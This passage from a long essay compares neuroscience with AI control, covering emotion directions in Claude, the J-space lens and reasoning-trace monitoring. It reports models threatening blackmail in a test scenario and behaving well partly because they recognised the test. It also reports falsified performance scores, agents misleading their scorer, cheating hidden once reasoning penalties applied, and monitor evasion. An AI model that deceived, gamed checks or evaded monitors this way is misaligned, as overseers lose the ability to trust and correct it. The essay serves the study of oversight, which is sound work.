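The comparison also leaves out much of what psychopathy involves, including the desires of people who have it. Robert Hare's checklist, the standard clinical measure, scores impulsiveness and a need for stimulation as well as a lack of empathy. In 2010, Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues reported that people with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens after taking amphetamine, which suggests a stronger response to reward. Someone who lacks concern for others may harm them for money, status or excitement, but a language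 model doesn't have these desires by default.

Claude's results only partly fit the comparison with psychopathy. The "desperate" direction activated when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, and the model then used that secret against him. Steering the model away from "nervous" increased blackmail and left fewer moral doubts in its reasoning, which resembles the fearlessness people often associate with psychopathy. But panic also increased blackmail and calm prevented it, which fits poorly with cold-blooded manipulation.

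The "loving" direction also became more active just before Claude replied to each of eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply. One of these messages was a complaint that Claude's last answer had been useless. So the model does more than classify the user's mood. A better test of its concern for others would be to give an agent a task it could finish only by hurting someone, and see whether activity related to that person's distress makes the agent stop.

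### An emotion's role without a body

The "desperate" direction and the amygdala can both push behaviour towards drastic action, but their connections are very different. Cells in the amygdala learn to predict bodily responses such as flinching, and their output can change heart rate and hormones. These changes persist, and someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Even Damasio's as-if loop, which can sometimes bypass the body, relies on associations with bodily changes, as *Unconscious knowledge* explains.

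Claude learned its emotion directions from text about people who had bodies. The directions are useful to the model when they help it produce suitable words, and pain and hunger do not correct them. They also do not belong to one individual, because the same directions apply to the user, the assistant and a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activity that continuously tracked a character's mood, even when the character hid it, but found nothing convincing. The model may instead use attention to retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text. They point out that a transformer can do this at any time, so it may be wrong to expect a lasting internal state.

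This difference could affect how long a model's desperation lasts. A frightened animal may stay dangerous after the threat has gone, because its body takes time to calm down. In a language model, the effect should last only while something in the context window keeps activating the desperation direction, so deleting the record of failed attempts might end it immediately. But if an agent saved that record to a file and loaded it later, it could become desperate again without any new setback.

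## What the brain suggests about controlling an AI system

Adding a single direction to Claude's internal activity changed how often it resorted to blackmail. The brain seems to have a permanent form of this control, since a small innate part steers a much larger learned one. Some people conclude that a simple overseer could control a very clever AI system. Others hope to copy the brain's self-restraint or social instincts, or to locate particular functions inside a model so people can monitor them.

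### From the hypothalamus to a simple overseer

The steering subsystem knows nothing about supermarkets or wages, yet it gets people with jobs and shopping lists to eat every day.

Hunger, pain and attachment shape human lives. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them bite their tongues badly or ruin their joints even after they have learned which actions cause injuries, because knowing about the danger doesn't fully replace feeling pain. Attachment keeps exhausted parents getting up at night for a crying baby.

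Contraception shows how this kind of steering can miss its target. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving descendants, but it did so partly by making sex rewarding, and for most of history the reward led to children often enough. Contraceptives separate the two, and women in many countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population stable. The hypothalamus still has control in the sense that people pursue the reward, but pursuing it no longer reliably produces the result that natural selection favoured.

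Dieting involves a conflict inside the brain. A dieter refuses food while hungry, perhaps for health or other people's approval. Byrnes would trace these motives to innate rewards too, so the steering subsystem as a whole may still be in control. But a designer who had installed hunger so that people would eat would not have predicted dieting. Dieters often give in to hunger, and most regain much of the weight they lose. Some now take semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brainstem. They have used what they learned to change the hunger signal, much as OpenAI's agents aimed in July to mislead their scorer.

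Hawkins expects designers to choose a safe replacement for the "old brain", but his argument in *A Thousand Brains* gives another reason for doubt. He blames the old brain for many of humanity's short-sighted and violent impulses, and urges people to thwart it and pursue goals of their own, such as preserving knowledge. If the human cortex can thwart the old brain, an artificial cortex might also thwart its overseer.

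Evolution had many generations to correct faulty drives, and each fault harmed only the animals that had it. The corrections still covered only conditions that people's ancestors had met, which did not include the contraceptive pill. AI developers release more capable models every few months, so they have far less time to find such errors.

An overseer's job is harder than the hypothalamus's in another way. Hunger depends on hormones and blood sugar, which a person can't change just by thinking of a good argument. An overseer that has to decide whether legal advice is honest has no such measurement. The brain is good evidence that simple signals can strongly influence a complicated learner, but weak evidence that the learner will do what the signals' designer intended.

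### Restraint and persistence

People don't depend entirely on hunger and pain to keep them out of trouble. They can also stop themselves, and psychologists measure this with the stop-signal task. A person presses a key as fast as possible whenever an arrow appears, but has to hold back if a tone follows. In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan described the task as a race between a process that makes the movement and one that stops it:

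stopping time = usual response time − delay at which the person stops half the time

If someone usually presses after 450 milliseconds, and stops half the time when the tone comes 230 milliseconds after the arrow, stopping takes about 220 milliseconds. Adam Aron and colleagues reported in 2003 that patients with damage to part of the right prefrontal cortex took longer to stop, and that those with more damage tended to be slower.

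Adam Hampshire and colleagues found in 2010 that the same area also responds when people detect an important signal that doesn't require them to stop, so it may be a less promising model for an AI system's built-in brake than it looks. In addition, the people in these experiments stop because they agreed to follow the instructions, which means their restraint depends on a goal.

In Miller and Cohen's theory, the prefrontal cortex restrains a habit by strengthening whatever serves the current goal. This matters for control because the mechanism works for any goal. It helps both a dieter walking past a bakery and a burglar waiting for hours until a family has gone to bed.

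A mechanism that simply protects an agent's current goal will protect it from a supervisor as well as from an irrelevant email. Suppose an agent is pursuing a mistaken goal with a strength of 2, and its supervisor's order to stop has a strength of 3, so the agent stops. If developers then add a goal signal of 2 to help the agent ignore distractions, the goal's strength rises to 4 and the agent continues despite the order. To ignore the email but obey the supervisor, the agent has to recognise who is interrupting and accept that the supervisor is allowed to change its goal.

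Anorexia nervosa may be an example of humans persisting in a harmful aim. People with the illness can keep restricting food even when it endangers their lives, although researchers disagree about how much of this behavior is self-control and how much is habit.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) separates the qualities that make an AI agent safe, such as honesty and obedience, from those that make it capable, such as self-motivation and cognitive control, which includes attending selectively and choosing wisely. The paper offers no experiment to support this division, but the division fits the prefrontal evidence. Developers could measure how often an agent returns to its task after an irrelevant interruption, and how often it drops the task when an authorised person tells it to. If training raised the first rate and lowered the second, the agent would have become more persistent and less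 controllable.

### Copying human social instincts

Restraint serves whatever goal a system has, so some researchers want to start with the goals. In *Two paths forward*, an essay in his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes two ways to do this. In the first, which he calls "controlled AGI", designers decide what the system should try to do, such as carry out a person's requests or design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and choose rewards and other methods to give it that aim.

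The second is "social-instinct AGI". Its designers would work out which circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem lead people to care about one another, remove what they could of rage and the lust for power, and build the rest into the machine. They would not choose its particular goals, but they would trust it because they understood how such instincts give rise to human motives.

Byrnes thinks researchers should work on both approaches. They can be combined, since social instincts might make a controlled system less dangerous if its main aim went wrong. Nobody knows whether either approach will work. He is somewhat more hopeful about building a system with social instincts, because these instincts sometimes produce altruism in people, while nature has no example of a controlled AGI.

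Experiments on mice support the idea that separate circuits can produce kind and cruel behaviour. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice that would normally attack pups, and the mice groomed the pups instead. Byrnes expects that designers could weaken the human drive behind picking fights and strengthen the one behind compassion for friends. He warns that such changes would have side effects, and that some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

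Byrnes's main objection to his own proposal is that the machine would not be a normal human being. If it were, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it would probably grow up without a human body or community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. Its instincts would also be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand only the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour. To show that such a machine was safe, researchers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral judgement, and nobody has one.

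A loving upbringing would not be enough without the instincts. Byrnes points to people who raised wolves or chimpanzees as family members and were sometimes terribly injured. A breeding experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959 supports his point. Belyaev's team bred only the tamest silver foxes and gave them no special training. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the researchers like dogs. Experience also matters, as studies of children from Romania's orphanages have shown, but its effects depend on innate dispositions. An AI system that kept learning would also keep changing after its carefully designed upbringing ended.

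Even a perfect copy of human instincts would include human faults, such as favouring one's own family and group and fighting wars. Intelligence doesn't reliably make people kinder, either. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers a thoroughly good person, with William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist ideas about intelligence. Companies would also be under pressure to loosen the limits on controlled systems, or to replace generous systems with social instincts with more selfish and competitive ones.

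Minai argues that complete control is incompatible with general intelligence, because an agent that can invent its own plans can also use that ability to deceive or disobey. He therefore proposes "bounded alignment", which means that an agent's behaviour is nearly always acceptable to nearly everyone it affects. He writes that people should expect no more of AI than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

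Part of this conclusion comes from Minai's definition of general intelligence, which requires an agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf. He also says even a robot waiter would need self-motivation and lifelong learning to be useful. But today's coding agents do a lot of useful work without learning from it in ordinary use, and several of OpenAI's agents in July were willing to end their own runs. Minai's claim that usefulness and danger can come from the same ability is more convincing, and it agrees with Byrnes's point about clever solutions and loopholes.

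The human standard is also much less reassuring when one system runs as many copies. Suppose one action in 10,000 is unacceptable. A person who takes 100 actions a day will do something unacceptable about once every 100 days. A million copies of an AI agent, each working at the same rate, would do so about 10,000 times a day.

We don't rely on good behaviour alone with trained animals. Guide-dog schools test their dogs and reject many of them, and owners keep even friendly dogs on a lead near traffic. If we should expect AI to be only this reliable, we have good reason to limit what an agent can reach and to keep checking what it does.

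### A workspace of unspoken words

To check an agent properly, people would like to know what it is considering as well as what it writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for representations that play a role like the one conscious thoughts play in people.

They drew on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, many specialised parts of the brain work at once outside our awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where all of these parts can use it for speech, reasoning and planning. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later linked this workspace to long-range connections that are densest in areas such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

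People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so Gurnee and colleagues searched for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer changes the activity at the last layer. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final activity / change in activity at this layer)

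word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, "norm" rescales the result to a standard size, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token. The average filters out effects specific to one text. If a small change along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in three texts, the average is 0.4, and the direction is probably related to spiders. If the effects are 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4, the average is 0.

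When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

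The researchers call these patterns the J-space. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer, but some tasks depend heavily on them. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active J-space patterns throughout a text reduced Claude's multi-step reasoning almost to zero, though Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts.

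In one experiment on restraint, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares this with how the prefrontal cortex suppresses an automatic response. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, since nobody can deliberately avoid a word without some record of which word to avoid. The J-space also holds plans. In another task, replacing "switch" with "repeat" there reversed the model's next choice. So the J-space supports both restraint and the pursuit of a goal, as the prefrontal cortex does.

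The comparison with the brain has limits. In people, a stimulus that enters awareness sets off a sudden burst of widespread activity after about a quarter of a second, and loops between brain areas keep it going. Claude has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues found some competition for entry to the J-space, but they don't know whether it works like the brain's. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop the theory it supports, but they also proposed several tests that could have counted against the resemblance.

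### Using the workspace for oversight

Anthropic used the lens to examine the blackmail scenario, in which Claude plays an email assistant. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers removed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. The lens also showed "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score.

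The researchers then tried to change the contents of the workspace. They trained a model on what it should say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the task itself. Afterwards, it behaved dishonestly less often, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space while it worked. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the patterns affected its behaviour.

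Training that changes internal activity could also make the lens less reliable. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning trace, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. If developers rewarded a model for a harmless-looking J-space, it might similarly learn to represent its plans in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

The lens already misses a good deal, because it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token and reveals little about the large amount of processing outside the J-space. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, confirmed the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he predicts that the lens will be useful for suggesting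 what to investigate but will miss some important things and raise many false alarms.

A method like this would be especially valuable if reasoning traces became less informative, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this was happening. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's traces compared with earlier models. OpenAI says models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to try to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

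Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activity through some of the same layers several times before writing the next token. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning traces than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged the company to lead work on a common standard for keeping traces readable. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper describing the monitoring of reasoning traces as valuable but "fragile".

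The loops make the architecture a little more like the brain, whose workspace also depends on repeated activity. This change could also make AI systems harder to supervise. Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on Claude, and researchers would have to test whether it works when the same layer does something different on each pass.

### Robustness, specification and verification

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out a broader programme for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They propose copying particular human strengths rather than copying people wholesale, because people are often biased and violent. They group their proposals under three headings from an earlier DeepMind framework.

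Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault shows a photograph of his chihuahua that an image-recognition system identifies as a microwave after a deliberate change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice. The programme proposes building detailed models of animals' sensory systems, finding out what makes them hard to fool, and giving AI systems the same properties. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias, who also co-wrote the programme, and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicted how its cells would respond to new kinds of video. The model is a step towards the first part of the proposal, but it doesn't show that an AI system would become harder to fool.

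Specification means getting a system to do what people intend, even when their instructions or rewards express it badly. To achieve this, the programme suggests training AI on brain data and working out the brain's reward functions. Progress on reward functions has been slow. Researchers now have detailed atlases of cell types in the hypothalamus, but Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that no one knows what reward function would make a brain-like system care whether people live or die.

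Verification, which the 2024 programme calls assurance, means checking that a system works as intended. This part has produced the most results. Han and colleagues used neuroscience's distinctions between kinds of thinking to find partly separate groups of neurons in language models, and the workspace study took its main hypothesis from a theory of consciousness. Neuroscience may deserve less credit for the workspace result than it seems to. Nanda had already expected models to have some kind of working memory, simply because the intermediate results of a multi-step calculation have to be kept somewhere. But the theory suggested which experiments to try, including the one in which Claude continued a Spanish passage while reporting that it was French.

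Mineault acknowledges that neuroscientists still understand little about many of the abilities that matter most for safety, such as how people balance competing rewards or imagine what others are thinking. Engineers will have little to copy until neuroscientists understand these abilities better.

### What people can do to a model but not to a brain

Some of the best ways to control a language model have no equivalent in neuroscience, because people have far more access to the model:

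| | A human brain | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nobody can make a second one | Anyone with the weights can run many identical copies |
| Retraining | Learning changes it, and nobody can restore an earlier state | Developers can change the weights or return to a saved version |
| Reading | Scanners and electrodes capture a small part of its activity | Developers can record every number |
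| Repeating a test | The person may remember the first attempt | A fresh copy has no memory of it |

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" inside an AI model and observed the effect. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person's thoughts, and a single point in a typical brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Developers can also give an agent the same temptation 1,000 times, then change one detail and repeat the test, which a psychologist couldn't do with a person.

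The same properties create dangers that don't arise with brains. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas people differ enough that they seldom all make the same mistake at once. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get the copies back. Retraining can remove good behavior as well as bad, and a person with access could remove either on purpose.

Complete access to the numbers doesn't mean understanding them, either. Byrnes doubts anyone could describe all the small tricks a charming salesperson has learned, and a model may contain millions of things that need this kind of study. An AI system that kept learning would also change while people examined it, and a company that paused to look might lose customers to one that didn't. The lens reduces part of this problem, since Nanda found that about ten short texts are enough to fit it to a new model, but someone still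 has to read the words it produces and decide what they mean.
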